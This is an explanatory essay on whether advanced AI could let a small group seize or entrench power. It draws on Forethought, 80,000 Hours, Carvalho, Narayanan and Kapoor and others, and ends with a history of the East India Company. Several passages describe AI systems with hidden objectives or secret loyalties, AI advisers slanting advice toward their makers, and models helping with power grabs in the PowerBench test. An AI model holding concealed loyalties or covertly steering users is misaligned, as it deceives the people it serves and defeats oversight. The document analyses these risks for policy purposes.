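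Chinese AI laboratories still want Nvidia's best chips. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, reported in November 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had all developed their latest models with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States bars from export to China. Laboratories that rent or smuggle these chips still depend on the same American supplier, much as Germany still depended on British territory when it used neutral cables. The Institute for Progress expected the share of Chinese computing rented abroad to grow to a third by the end of 2027, which suggests that Chinese chips are not yet both good enough and plentiful. The November rule may reduce this dependence, because Chinese companies that lose their rented Nvidia chips are likely to buy from Huawei instead.

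## The argument that advanced AI could let a small group rule

A government that uses a chokepoint still needs many people to cooperate. Officials draft the rules, companies follow them and customs officers inspect shipments, and any of these people can leak, resign or work slowly. Some AI researchers and philosophers argue that advanced AI could eventually do all of this work, and that whoever commanded it could then rule without anyone else's agreement. 80,000 Hours, a career-advice non-profit, ranks this risk second among the world's most pressing problems, partly because of research by Forethought, an institute that studies the effects of advanced AI.

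The argument concerns AI far more capable than the systems of 2025. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, considers AI that surpasses the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and breaking into computers, and that can run robots good enough to replace soldiers. *Extreme power concentration*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, assumes that such AI reliably does what its operators want, so the danger comes from the operators.

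### Definitions of rule by a few

Stead and Hobbs split extreme power concentration into three conditions: a small group acquires power through AI, uses it to disempower a majority of people, and entrenches the result so that nobody can reverse it.

A group can acquire power through AI by having better models than anyone else. It might build that lead over years, gain it suddenly when AI starts to improve itself, or take over someone else's systems by hacking or force. It might instead own the chips and data centres, or gain more than others from AI that everyone can use. For example, a government with a large security service gets more out of automated surveillance than its citizens do, and a developer could sell its models to the whole world and still keep nearly all the profit.

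Disempowerment can be political, as in a coup or the capture of regulators by companies. It can be economic, if wages collapse or one country's economy far outgrows the rest. It can also come from automated policing, overwhelming military strength or control over what people know. Stead and Hobbs then list five ways in which it could become permanent:

- *Unitary leadership.* A leader who has loyal AI systems may no longer need the generals, officials or board members who could remove a leader in the past.
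- *Human redundancy.* People lose their bargaining power if machines do the work, the fighting and the law enforcement.
- *Entrenched superiority.* A lead in AI that keeps growing protects a regime from the foreign rivals who might otherwise have brought it down.
- *Values lock-in.* Leaders die and societies change their minds, but the values built into AI systems could persist.
- *Technological dependency.* A society may become unable to function without the AI systems it has.

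Unlike the other four, dependency also constrains the rulers, because a regime that cannot run its country without AI is vulnerable to anyone who can disrupt that AI.

Stead and Hobbs set demanding conditions. They write of "global disempowerment", so the majority in their definition seems to be a majority of humanity. On that reading, a dictator who took away all political influence from China's 1.4 billion people would not meet the definition, because they are only about a sixth of the world's population.

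80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, a profile that Hadshar published in April 2025 and revised that December, describes the danger as a small number of people making all of the important decisions about the future. By this standard, power is still widely spread. No country earns more than a quarter of the world's income. Walmart's revenue, the largest of any company, equals about 0.6% of world economic output, and even that overstates its share because revenue includes the cost of the goods it resells. The profile covers only power held by humans and treats takeover by AI systems as a separate problem.

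Forethought's report focuses more narrowly on the seizure of a sovereign state. 80,000 Hours' earlier version of the profile, *AI-enabled power grabs*, also dealt mainly with coups. Hadshar's revision added wealth and control of information as other routes to concentrated power. It treats a coup as one step towards extreme concentration, since even the world's most powerful government does not make every important decision. The table applies the three definitions to four invented cases.

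| Case | Stead and Hobbs | 80,000 Hours | Forethought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers use AI to seize a country of 50 million people | No | No | Yes |
| A group seizes every government, rules for ten years and then falls | No | Yes, while it lasts | Yes |
| A few executives steer every major government for good, while elections go on | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
| Three AI companies take most of the profits and wages fall, but governments can still tax them and break them up | No | No | No |

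Many people would call the last case a concentration of power. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, describes the risk as power and resources gathering in a few groups and the benefits being unfairly divided, which would include this case. Readers who use that milder sense will think power concentration is already happening, while Stead and Hobbs are describing something that has never happened anywhere.

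The agreement between the stricter definitions is weaker evidence than it looks, because Hadshar wrote the profile, co-wrote the coup report and commented on drafts by Stead and Hobbs.

### The argument in five premises

None of these writers sets the argument out formally, but it comes to something like this:

1. AI will become able to replace human labour in general, including the labour of soldiers and officials.
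2. A few people will control the best systems.
3. Those people will be able to act without the consent of others.
4. Laws, elections, strikes, rival companies and rival states will fail to stop them.
5. The result will lock in.

The kind of concentration Stead and Hobbs describe requires all five premises to be true. Someone who gives each premise a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give the conclusion about a 17% chance (0.7⁵). At 90% each the figure is 59%, and at 50% it is 3%, so modest disagreements about the premises greatly change the conclusion's probability. 80,000 Hours thinks the outcome is far from guaranteed but likely enough to be very worrying. Even a 3% chance of permanent rule by a handful of people would justify a good deal of effort to prevent it.

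Earlier machines mostly replaced physical work, and displaced workers moved to jobs that used their minds. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, argues that this may not be possible with AI, because it competes with people at thinking too. The timing is very uncertain. In one survey, AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but a 50% chance that all occupations would be fully automated only by 2116. These questions are nearly the same, so the 69-year gap makes the survey weak evidence about timing. 80,000 Hours also says human work could become more valuable for a time, if a few tasks that only people can do slow down everything else.

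Training the best models is expensive, which keeps the number of developers small, and companies already use some models that they have not released. As models become more dangerous, developers have good reasons to restrict access further, but that leaves the strongest systems with a few executives and officials. Stead and Hobbs write that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two thirds of the world's AI compute. This is probably too high, since Epoch AI's estimate of 71% also includes Meta and Oracle. The more important uncertainty is whether one developer could stay far ahead of the others, for example by using AI to speed up its own research.

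Large undertakings have always required persuading many people to take part. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon employs 1.5 million. If AI could supply the workforce, its owner would not have to persuade anyone. Forethought estimates that by 2030 a leading company could afford to run between 1 and 10 billion AI workers, each working five times as many hours as a person. That estimate assumes that AI will need no more computation than a human brain for the same work. If it needed a thousand times more, the same chips would run between 1 and 10 million.

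In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar said that today's checks and balances evolved over centuries to work at human speeds and might not carry over to AI speeds. Hadshar described a United States that still holds elections, but where a small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment. Voters go along with this because they are getting rich, and the candidate who offers the best material benefits wins. Of the argument's premises, the failure of checks and balances has the least evidence behind it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of ways AI could cause a catastrophe, points out that concentration of power alone does not establish permanent disempowerment, and that anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment has to explain why the mechanisms for correcting it would fail. Hadshar's reasons are speed, secrecy and the loss of people's economic importance.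 These are plausible, but people who stand to lose power usually fight to keep it.

**Lock-in.** *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) compares AI with constitutions and scriptures, which have lasted for centuries partly because people could copy them unchanged. A regime could likewise copy an AI workforce that held its values. It would also face fewer threats, since strikes and uprisings would achieve little against an automated economy and army, and a regime that ruled the world would have no foreign rivals.

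The argument may not need a small group's rule to be irreversible. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* finds the idea of an inescapable state hard to define and proposes a weaker test, which an event meets if it could easily have gone another way and its effects will probably last for a meaningful part of civilisation's future. A regime that could fall at any time but never does would pass this test.

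### Seizing a state

Forethought's report names three ways in which advanced AI could make coups more likely.

The first is *loyalty to institutional leaders*. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd and civil servants can refuse an illegal order, but AI systems that replaced them might obey a single person. Forethought does not expect this to happen by default, because there will be pressure to make AI follow the law. But it worries that a head of state might demand obedience during a crisis, or that a military might rush to buy AI systems without deciding whether they should obey the law or their commander when the two conflict.

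AI could also have *secret loyalties*, appearing to serve an institution while actually serving one person or group. Forethought thinks the leaders of AI companies pose the greatest risk here. Researchers have already demonstrated models with hidden objectives, though 80,000 Hours describes these examples as basic and easy to detect. Auditors could still miss such objectives if they have weaker AI than the company they inspect or lack full access.

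The remaining factor is *exclusive access*. A few executives or officials might be the only people able to use AI that outperforms human experts at strategy, weapons research and hacking. This would make the other two dangers worse by helping a leader hide a plan and carry it out.

Coups have sometimes needed very few people. The profile cites 60 soldiers who deposed the president of Dahomey in 1967 and 10 who carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. The political scientist Naunihal Singh explains such cases as coordination games, in which plotters win by convincing everyone else that resistance is hopeless. But the governments of Dahomey and Ghana were weak, and mature democracies almost never have coups. The plotters also needed followers as soon as they had won. AI would therefore change what happens after a coup more than the coup itself, because a ruler could use it to replace those followers.

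Forethought's argument does not depend on one developer being far ahead, because an official or executive at any of several leading institutions could misuse their position. It also does not depend on the AI being safe to use, because plotters might trust AI systems whose real aims nobody had noticed, and later lose power to them. Visibly unreliable AI would probably deter plotters, though.

### Wealth that bypasses institutions

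Carvalho, an economist at Oxford, reaches a similar conclusion without assuming a coup. He argues that rich countries have promised pensions and health care that they cannot pay for without faster growth. The US Treasury puts the unfunded part of its obligations at $79.5 trillion over the next 75 years. Governments also fear falling behind China. For both reasons, he argues, they will exempt AI companies from the usual rules on land, energy and data, finance them and guard their secrets. Carvalho calls this partnership between state and industry the "AI complex".

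Cheap capital and light regulation would let the AI complex buy up other industries, from energy to logistics. It could also squeeze the companies it did not buy, through the *hold-up problem*. Suppose a firm spends $10 million a year on accountants and replaces them with an AI service that costs $2 million. Going back to accountants would cost $10 million a year plus the expense of rehiring, so the supplier could raise its price about fivefold before the firm would consider it. A rival with an equally good service would prevent this, and Carvalho accepts that the leading suppliers would have to act together. The fragmented use of AI models in 2026 suggests that they cannot yet do so.

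AI companies would gain political power through taxes as well as lobbying. Governments tax wages, so if wages shrank, governments would have to negotiate with AI companies for much of their revenue. 80,000 Hours similarly argues that rulers look after their citizens partly because healthy, contented people work and pay taxes, and that this reason would disappear. Carvalho adds that companies could refuse service to governments or firms they disliked. If most of a country's thinking work ran on foreign AI, a refusal would have the effect of a general strike.

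This argument depends on advanced AI staying expensive. In January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model apparently trained cheaply, Carvalho judged it much more likely than before that advanced AI would become cheap. If anyone can run excellent AI on their own computer, a threat to cut them off means little. The profits may then go to companies that build applications on top of the models, as internet profits went to Google and Amazon rather than to the makers of internet equipment.

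But Carvalho thinks that democracy would be in danger even if AI were cheap, because owners of capital would no longer need workers. Feudal lords lived off their peasants and had to protect them. A family that owns a car factory today must sell cars, pay staff and pay taxes. With good enough robots, it could use the factory to make household servants and farmhands, produce what it needs on its own land, and leave the state with no transactions to tax. This scenario is the weakest part of the essay, because the family would still need chips, metals and electricity. The supply chain for advanced chips runs through several countries, so the family would have to trade to get its robots. Carvalho calls this path a "tail risk", an unlikely but disastrous outcome.

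### One country outgrowing the rest

A country could also come to dominate the world by growing faster than everyone else, without attacking anyone. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this with a simple model. In ordinary exponential growth, where the economy has size eᵗ at time t, a country one period ahead of the rest stays e times, or about 2.7 times, as large for ever. If growth itself accelerates, so that the size is e^(t²), the ratio becomes

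e^((t+1)²) / e^(t²) = e^(2t+1)

which is about 20 when t = 1 and 148 when t = 2. The leader has no better policies than the others and is only further along the same curve, yet its advantage explodes.

The model assumes that growth accelerates and that nobody copies the leader. MacAskill and Moorhouse support the first assumption with an estimate for automated factories that build more factories. If such factories can double in two years and three quarters of them work on expansion, their number grows 75% every two years, or 32% a year. If a country with a quarter of world output grew at that rate across its entire economy from the first day, while the rest of the world grew at 3%, it would have 99% of world output after about 23 years. This would require that the rest of the world not buy, steal or reinvent the technology during that time.

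80,000 Hours lists further obstacles to one country outgrowing the rest of the world. The country would probably have to start with more than half of world output, give up the gains from trade, and stop its own citizens and companies from spreading the technology. Its factions would also have to trust one another, because any of them could later outgrow the others. 80,000 Hours still thinks this is possible for an actor with a very determined and coordinated plan, or one that claimed the resources of space before anyone else, though it is unsure whether the actor could defend that claim.

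### Control of what people know

People could resist any of these developments if they understood them in time, but 80,000 Hours describes several ways they might not. Companies and governments may keep their most advanced work secret, or events may move too fast for anyone without the best AI to follow. Lobbyists could use AI to tailor persuasion to each legislator. People may also rely on AI advisers that favour the companies that built them, either because the companies intended it or because nobody checked.

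The profile illustrates the last of these with an invented story. By 2032, an AI company called Apex supplies the systems the US government runs on. The president proposes to block its merger with a competitor, which would give the merged company 60% of the computing power behind American AI. Apex's systems generate economic models that predict a collapse if the merger is blocked. The public's own AI assistants, mostly made by the same two companies, tell them that the merger is in the national interest, and the president's proposal is dropped without a fight.

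80,000 Hours calls this the least studied of its routes and doubts that it would be enough by itself. The evidence is better for surveillance than for persuasion. Beraja and colleagues, whom Carvalho cites, found that Chinese local governments bought facial-recognition systems after unrest, and that the systems helped to suppress it. China also exports the technology to many countries, especially autocracies and weak democracies. These cases give some support to the lock-in premise, because they show existing governments becoming harder to challenge, but they are little evidence about whether a new group could take power.

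### Debts to the study of platforms

Much of this resembles the criticism of Amazon and Google. Khan accused Amazon of placing its own pillows above a merchant's, and an AI adviser that favors its maker's interests does much the same. A company that refuses to supply AI is likewise using its control of a chokepoint. Carvalho also argues that regulators should return to an older concern of antitrust and limit how much of the economy one person controls. When Senator John Sherman proposed the law later used against Standard Oil, he told the Senate that "we should not submit to an autocrat of trade" any more than to an emperor.

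Control through chains of ownership needs a different measure from the HHI. Suppose an investor buys 51% of a company worth $100 billion. That company buys 51% of ten others worth $10 billion each, and each of those buys 51% of ten more worth $1 billion each. The investor now controls 111 companies with a combined value of $300 billion, but has a claim on only 51% of the earnings of the first tier, 26% of the second and 13% of the third, an average of 30%. If the companies sell different things, no market's HHI has changed. Carvalho suggests measuring these chains directly, along with how much of the economy relies on each firm.

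Critics of platforms worry about the terms on which merchants sell and users find things, and they usually look to the state for a remedy. Forethought, like Stead and Hobbs, worries that advanced AI could let a small group rule over people, and that this threat may come from the state itself. On this view, a president with an obedient automated army would be more dangerous than a company with 90% of searches. A platform is powerful because people depend on it, which gives it reason to keep them, whereas the rulers in these scenarios are dangerous because they no longer depend on people.

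### Proposed safeguards

Forethought wants AI developers to add rules against helping with coups to their government contracts and to the documents that govern their models' behaviour, and to have several independent groups test whether the models comply. It also wants developers to audit models for secret loyalties and to have security that holds against their own senior executives. Under its proposals, developers would tell outsiders what their models can do and how they are using their compute, and would share the most advanced capabilities with several independent parties.

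Forethought proposes that governments make these measures compulsory and that both the legislature and the executive build the technical expertise to check them. It also proposes that government AI should serve no party's interests, that armies should buy AI from several suppliers, and that no one person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup. It advises against merging all AI development into a single national project unless that is necessary to reduce other risks.

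Other proposals would spread the technology more widely. MacAskill and Moorhouse would distribute data centres and chip production across democratic countries, and Carvalho wants America's allies to build their own AI systems. Carvalho would also fill some seats in the legislature by lot, as ancient Athens filled its councils, so that ordinary citizens could directly defend their interests against an elite connected to the AI industry. Carvalho thinks this could also strengthen civic engagement and trust in politics, though with some loss of expertise. *How to make the future better*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends giving citizens wide access to very capable AI advisers.

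Measures to prevent a small group from seizing power can conflict. Closer government supervision makes it harder for a company to seize power but easier for an official. Sharing powerful models widely prevents exclusive access but may help someone make a biological weapon. A single developer would have less reason to cut corners on safety than several in a race, and 80,000 Hours acknowledges that the net effect of concentration on other AI risks is unclear.

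Researchers have begun to test one safeguard, the rule that models should refuse to help people take power illegitimately. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 American and Chinese models with requests for help with gaining or removing power. The requests named no method, so models could only be refusing because of the goal. The models refused 3.1% of requests to gain power at nobody's expense, 14.5% of requests to weaken someone else without gaining from it, and 23.6% of requests to take power from someone for oneself. Refusals of these power grabs rose from 13.8% when the target was an individual to 41.3% when it was a whole society. Average refusal rates ranged from about 1% to 35% across models.

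The models were therefore most cautious about the kinds of power-seeking with the highest stakes, but they still helped with more than half of the attempts to take power from a society. Many of the requests were for advice that a person could also get from a book or a consultant. The test measures how models respond to ordinary users, whereas Forethought is concerned with people such as a head of state or the chief executive of an AI company, who may be able to change what the model refuses.

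Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many of its proposed safeguards while trying to seize power. It answers that no one person can remove outside oversight or technically enforced contract terms, and that some leaders will consider seizing power only if they see a clear opportunity.

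## The argument that power will stay spread

People who doubt that AI will let a few rule everyone else disagree about where the argument fails. Some think no lead in AI will last, because competitors will copy it and users will keep most of the benefit. Others think someone may get far ahead, but that laws, employers and voters will still restrain them. A smaller number think life under a few rulers might be tolerable. Another group wants some concentration, arguing that a handful of AI developers would be easier to control than hundreds. 80,000 Hours lists arguments of all these kinds against its own position.

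### Competition and turnover

A developer's price can exceed that of the next-best product only by the value customers would lose by switching. This limits the hold-up problem that Carvalho describes, even for a developer that is somewhat ahead of its rivals. Suppose two AI services each cost $5,000 a year to run, and one saves a law firm $110,000 while the other saves it $100,000. Competition can push the weaker service's price down to about $5,000, so the better one can charge about $15,000 before the firm would switch, which leaves the firm about $95,000. The developer earns the value of its lead, which may be a small part of what AI is worth to the customer.

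80,000 Hours accepts that competition of this sort could make people more equal, since everyone would have access to better and better models. AI might also make governments more transparent, or make direct democracy practical by gathering the preferences of millions of voters. A local newspaper that can't afford an accountant might have AI read every contract its city signs, but the city can use AI too, and may benefit more from it.

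Young companies also displace old ones. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay on automation and inequality, Trammell and Patel (2025) attribute a significant part of annual economic growth to small new firms that expand quickly by taking business from established ones. TikTok took business from Facebook fast enough to undermine the FTC's case against Meta. The historical record is mixed, though, and Wu's history of American information industries describes a series of monopolies. Trammell and Patel also expect automation to weaken this turnover. Today some founders get rich without inheriting anything, but if AI systems do the work of founding companies, whoever already owns the AI will own the new companies too.

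*All Watched Over* (2026) raises a different objection, that computers became smaller and more widely distributed from the 1970s, whereas AI runs in ever larger data centres. The few who can afford such systems might capture all the value the systems create. But high costs would lead to this only if the owners colluded or one of them pulled far ahead.

### Wealth after automation

The French economist Thomas Piketty argued in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) that inequality tends to grow for generations unless wars, taxes or spendthrift heirs interrupt it, because the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future.

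Their reason is that machines have always needed workers. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so when the rich accumulate more capital, each piece of it earns less and wages rise. Economists describe how strong this effect is with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ, which is the percentage by which firms raise their use of machines relative to workers when wages rise by 1% relative to the cost of machines. In the standard model,

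capital income / wages = a × k^((σ − 1)/σ)

Here k is the amount of capital per worker and a is a constant. Suppose capital earns a third of all income, and k then quadruples. If σ is 0.5, capital's share falls to 11%. If σ is 2, the share rises to 50%. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates, which found that capital does not substitute easily for labour, at least in the United States. They expect this to change once AI and robots can do all the work that people do.

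If wages then shrank towards nothing, income would be as unequal as the ownership of capital. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. The highest income Gini on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Small investors also cannot buy into most private companies, whose share of American corporate capital has grown from 8% in 2000 to 19%. Poor countries would lose their main way of catching up, which is to bring modern equipment to low-wage workers.

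The economist Brian Albrecht argues in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) that capital's share of income can rise and still be far from 100%. He finds it plausible that AI will make it easier to substitute capital for labour, and that capital might end up with 60 or 70% of income. For labour's share to vanish, either people must have no comparative advantage left in any task, or capital must grow without limit. In the example where σ is 2, capital per worker would have to grow about 39,000-fold before capital's share reached 99%.

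Investors will keep building only while the return covers the equipment's loss of value and the 3 to 5% a year that savers want for waiting to spend their money. Suppose the return on AI equipment never falls below 20%, however much is built. If the equipment loses 10% of its value a year and savers want 4%, investors need 14%, so building continues forever. If each new generation of AI makes the last one obsolete and equipment loses 30% a year, investors need 34% and will stop at some point. Fast progress makes AI a better substitute for workers, but it also lowers the value of existing AI equipment. Albrecht therefore calls the end of labour income a knife-edge case, and reports that the writer Séb Krier reached much the same conclusion.

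They also disagree about taxes. Trammell and Patel think a steeply progressive worldwide tax on capital is essentially the only way to keep inequality from becoming extreme. Albrecht replies that such a tax would hurt workers as long as there are still workers. If investors require a 5% return after tax, a 50% tax leads them to build only what earns at least 10% before tax, so workers have fewer machines to work with and earn less. Trammell and Patel admit that the tax would slow growth and that owners would move their capital to avoid it. In their example, a country raises its tax and an investor puts all new investment abroad. The investor would have twice as much capital abroad as at home within a decade if returns are 5% a year, and within a year if returns are 100%.

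In *Dos Capital*, a commentary on the exchange, Zvi complains that people who make economic arguments about AI often leave their key assumptions unstated. Much of this dispute is about timing. Trammell and Patel describe a world in which machines can do everything, while Albrecht mostly describes the transition to it, so both accounts could be right. Useful evidence would be whether machines are starting to reproduce themselves without human labour. Trammell discusses how to measure this in Forethought's *Will Automation Cause Runaway Inequality?*.

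Neither side claims that unequal wealth determines who holds political power. Trammell and Patel think that, as long as democracy lasts, redistribution would become easier, because a government would no longer need to reward hard work and because voters tend to see inherited fortunes as undeserved. They do not assume that democracy will last on its own.

### AI as normal technology

The best-known argument that existing institutions will withstand AI is the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They use "normal" to mean that AI resembles electricity or the internet, which had enormous effects over several decades.

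"AI as Normal Technology" separates four steps. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people decide to use the products, and organisations then rearrange their work, rules and habits around them. Each step has its own speed limit. Factory owners gained little from electricity for nearly forty years after Edison's first central power station, because they had to redesign their buildings around the production line. Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. One of the inputs to a commercial tool for predicting sepsis was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for it. The tool did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

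*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a follow-up by the same pair, adds that many limits on AI's power lie outside the AI. Improving its own design would not by itself let a model get a drug approved or rebuild a factory. If they are right, a developer with a far better model would still have to wait for hospitals, banks and regulators to adopt it, and competitors could catch up in the meantime.

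Their essay treats power as the ability to change one's environment, which is the older sense of power *to* do something. It argues that no AI will be meaningfully more capable than people who have AI to help them. This responds to the fear that AI itself will take control, but it leaves open which humans end up with power over the others, since the people with the AI could be a few executives.

Narayanan and Kapoor list concentration of power, along with mass surveillance and inequality, among the risks that matter most if AI is a normal technology. To keep power spread, they want governments to promote competition and open models, and to have several regulators instead of one.

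The essay's argument also has a large gap, because it leaves out military AI on the ground that this involves classified capabilities and needs separate study. Forethought's coup scenarios depend on military AI. Armies may adopt AI as slowly as hospitals do, but the essay gives no reason to expect this, and 80,000 Hours worries that a war or an arms race would speed up adoption.

In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan concede that an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. They were replying to Thompson's *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), which accepted their view of jobs but not their view of danger. An official plotting a coup is more like an attacker than an organisation such as a hospital, because the plot needs the AI to work for only a few people, and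 perhaps only once. Slow adoption is therefore a better defence against a company that gradually buys up the economy than against a sudden seizure of power.

Other critics dispute the comparison with past technologies. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* accepts that the effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with electricity or the internet. In a conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says the framework holds "unless/until there's a discontinuity". Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether there will be one.

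Kapoor and Narayanan have recently put more weight on reform. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still expect human and organisational change to set the pace, and they call institutions an important source of stability. But they also say that adapting to advanced AI will take "dramatic institutional change", which is similar to Hadshar's worry that today's checks and balances evolved to work at human speed.

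### The case for fewer developers

Spreading AI also spreads the means of doing harm. Suppose 1,000 groups each have an AI that could help make a biological weapon, and each has a 0.1% chance of misusing it in a given year. The chance that at least one group misuses it that year is 63%, compared with 0.5% if only five groups have it. The calculation assumes that the groups act independently and that no defences stop the attack, but it explains why people who fear engineered pandemics are uneasy about giving everyone the strongest AI.

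Competition creates a second danger, because a developer that stops for six months to test its model may lose its customers to one that doesn't. Five companies can agree to slow down together more easily than fifty, and a single project has nobody to race. With fewer developers, inspectors would also have fewer data centres to watch. 80,000 Hours adds that if one country held all the power, the risk of war between great powers would disappear.

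Some people therefore want a single project. In November 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Others have proposed an international body that alone could develop the most advanced systems. In the closest precedent, the Baruch Plan of 1946, the United States offered to hand atomic energy to an international authority, but the Soviet Union rejected the plan.

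Supporters of a single AI project can point out that nuclear weapons have not made any American president a dictator. A president would need the cooperation of many officers to blackmail the country with them, and a project could likewise divide control of its AI among many officials. The project would lose this safeguard if it automated those officials' jobs.

Nuclear non-proliferation is the usual model for restricting a dangerous technology, but Kapoor and Narayanan doubt it can work for AI. Making a nuclear bomb takes enriched uranium, which is hard to get. Because AI has no equivalent and its basic techniques are well known, they think restrictions could delay others by a few months at most. A government that wanted a longer delay would have to ban open-weight models and then control what researchers may publish. If a breakthrough then made training cheap, these restrictions would all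 fail at once. A world with few models would also be more exposed to shared flaws, as when most computers ran Windows and one flaw let a worm spread among them.

Both sides can use the risk of theft in their arguments. If thieves have a 2% chance a year of stealing any given developer's best model, the chance that they rob at least one of five developers is 9.6%, so having a single project makes theft less likely. But a thief who robs one of the five gets something close to what the other four already have, while a thief who robs the only project becomes its only equal. A foreign government might also sabotage a national project or attack its data centres if it expected the project to give its rival permanent dominance. This could start the war that the project's supporters hoped to prevent. 80,000 Hours similarly argues that the process of concentrating power could push governments and companies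 into reckless bets because nobody wants to lose.

Safety arguments can also benefit the companies that already lead. A strict licence that is only a nuisance to a large developer may put a small one out of business. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, written after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in protest, argues that the industry has been allowed to set the terms of the debate and has cultivated a myth of its own genius. Talk of extinction makes the industry's products sound more powerful. This is a reason to have people outside the industry check the claims, but it does not show that they are false, and Coxon was accusing his own employer of gambling with people's lives.

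Restricting AI means giving someone the power to restrict it. Kapoor and Narayanan call a government measure "extraordinary" to the extent that it acts before anyone has demonstrated a harm, restricts people who did not cause it, and bypasses normal law-making. An emergency order that let one agency approve or forbid every new model would do all three. They doubt that governments would give up such powers, since the next powerful technology would raise the same fears. They cite encryption as a hopeful precedent. The US government tried to restrict it with export controls and a criminal investigation of a programmer, but courts and later administrations undid those restrictions, and encryption later made online banking possible.

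Kapoor and Narayanan would rather spend the effort on *resilience*, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Laboratories that sell synthetic DNA can screen their orders, and hospitals can use AI to find flaws in their own software. This spreads the defence among many organisations, but each has to do its part, and Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the US government has a poor record of coordinating such work. If a government is too weak to build resilience, it may be more tempted to rely on a single emergency power.

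Warnings about concentration can also backfire. 80,000 Hours fears that they could inspire ambitious people to try to seize power, or lead each side to try to seize it before the others do. It advises most people to keep the risk in mind instead of working on it directly, and prefers measures that would be of little use to someone planning a takeover. One example is an audit for hidden loyalties, which can catch tampering by an AI as well as by a person. Publishing a detailed plan of how a takeover might work is much riskier.

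### Life under a few rulers

Even if power did concentrate, people might live well. 80,000 Hours considers the possibility that AI would create enough wealth to make most people better off than the richest are today, if their rulers allowed it. Autocrats repress people partly to stay in power, so a ruler who was certain of keeping it would have less reason to censor or torture anyone. The rulers might also be decent people who took control reluctantly, to stop others from racing to build unsafe AI.

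80,000 Hours finds none of this very convincing. People willing to seize power probably have other bad traits, and those who start out well would face no consequences for changing their minds. The Khmer Rouge killed about a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979. The argument about repression is the most interesting of the three because it depends on the rulers being impossible to remove, which is what Stead and Hobbs fear most. If the rulers were cruel for reasons other than self-protection, such as spite or ideology, nobody could stop them.

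A kind ruler could still do lasting damage by being wrong. The Romans kept slaves with little moral concern. Later societies changed their minds partly because opponents of slavery could argue, organise and eventually win. A regime that never had to listen to them could have made the Roman view permanent.

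## Can a company outgrow the state?

Laws, courts and elections can restrain an AI company only while the state remains stronger than the company. Writers who doubt that the state will remain stronger usually cite the English East India Company, which began as a group of spice merchants and ended up taxing and ruling much of India with its own army.

### From merchants to rulers

In 1600 Elizabeth I gave the East India Company a charter and a monopoly on English trade in the Indian Ocean. Andrew Phillips and Jason Sharman, in *Outsourcing Empire* (2020), call it a *company-state*, a chartered trading company that held sovereign powers abroad and had considerable freedom in using them. According to a review of the book in the London Review of Books, the governments that created such companies were ambitious but knew they were weak. England and the Netherlands had largely missed the most profitable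 early conquests and faced stronger enemies in Europe. Chartering merchants let them expand in Asia without paying for it directly.

The Company acquired its powers gradually. *Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty* (Srivastava, 2022) traces them through the charters and the records of 16,740 meetings of directors and shareholders. The founding charter let the Company make laws, as long as they did not conflict with England's. From 1661 it could raise its own forces and make peace with non-Christian rulers. It gained control of Bombay in 1669 and could mint money from 1677.

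These powers meant little on land for a long time. Before 1750 the Company rarely had more than a thousand soldiers in India, and it formally submitted to the Mughal emperor. Then the Mughal empire began to break up, and Britain's wars with France spread to India. In 1756 the ruler of Bengal captured the Company's fort at Calcutta. Robert Clive retook the city for the Company and defeated the ruler at the Battle of Plassey in 1757.

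In 1765 the East India Company obtained the right to collect Bengal's taxes from the Mughal emperor. That gave it about 10 million taxpayers, twice the population of England, though Clive told Parliament in 1769 that it had 20 million subjects. The Company used the taxes to pay soldiers, who conquered more people to tax. Clive put its army at 50,000 men in 1769. By 1803 it had about 200,000, roughly twice as many as the British Army, according to the historian William Dalrymple in a 2026 *New York Times* essay that DT Next reprinted as *How the world’s most powerful company was dismantled*.

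Distance made the Company hard to supervise. A letter to India took about five months, so its officials could start a war and make peace before London had replied to their first report. The directors also used their two overlords against each other. They told their agents to obtain Mughal permits in the Company's name, not the English nation's, so that the Crown could not claim authority over what the permits allowed.

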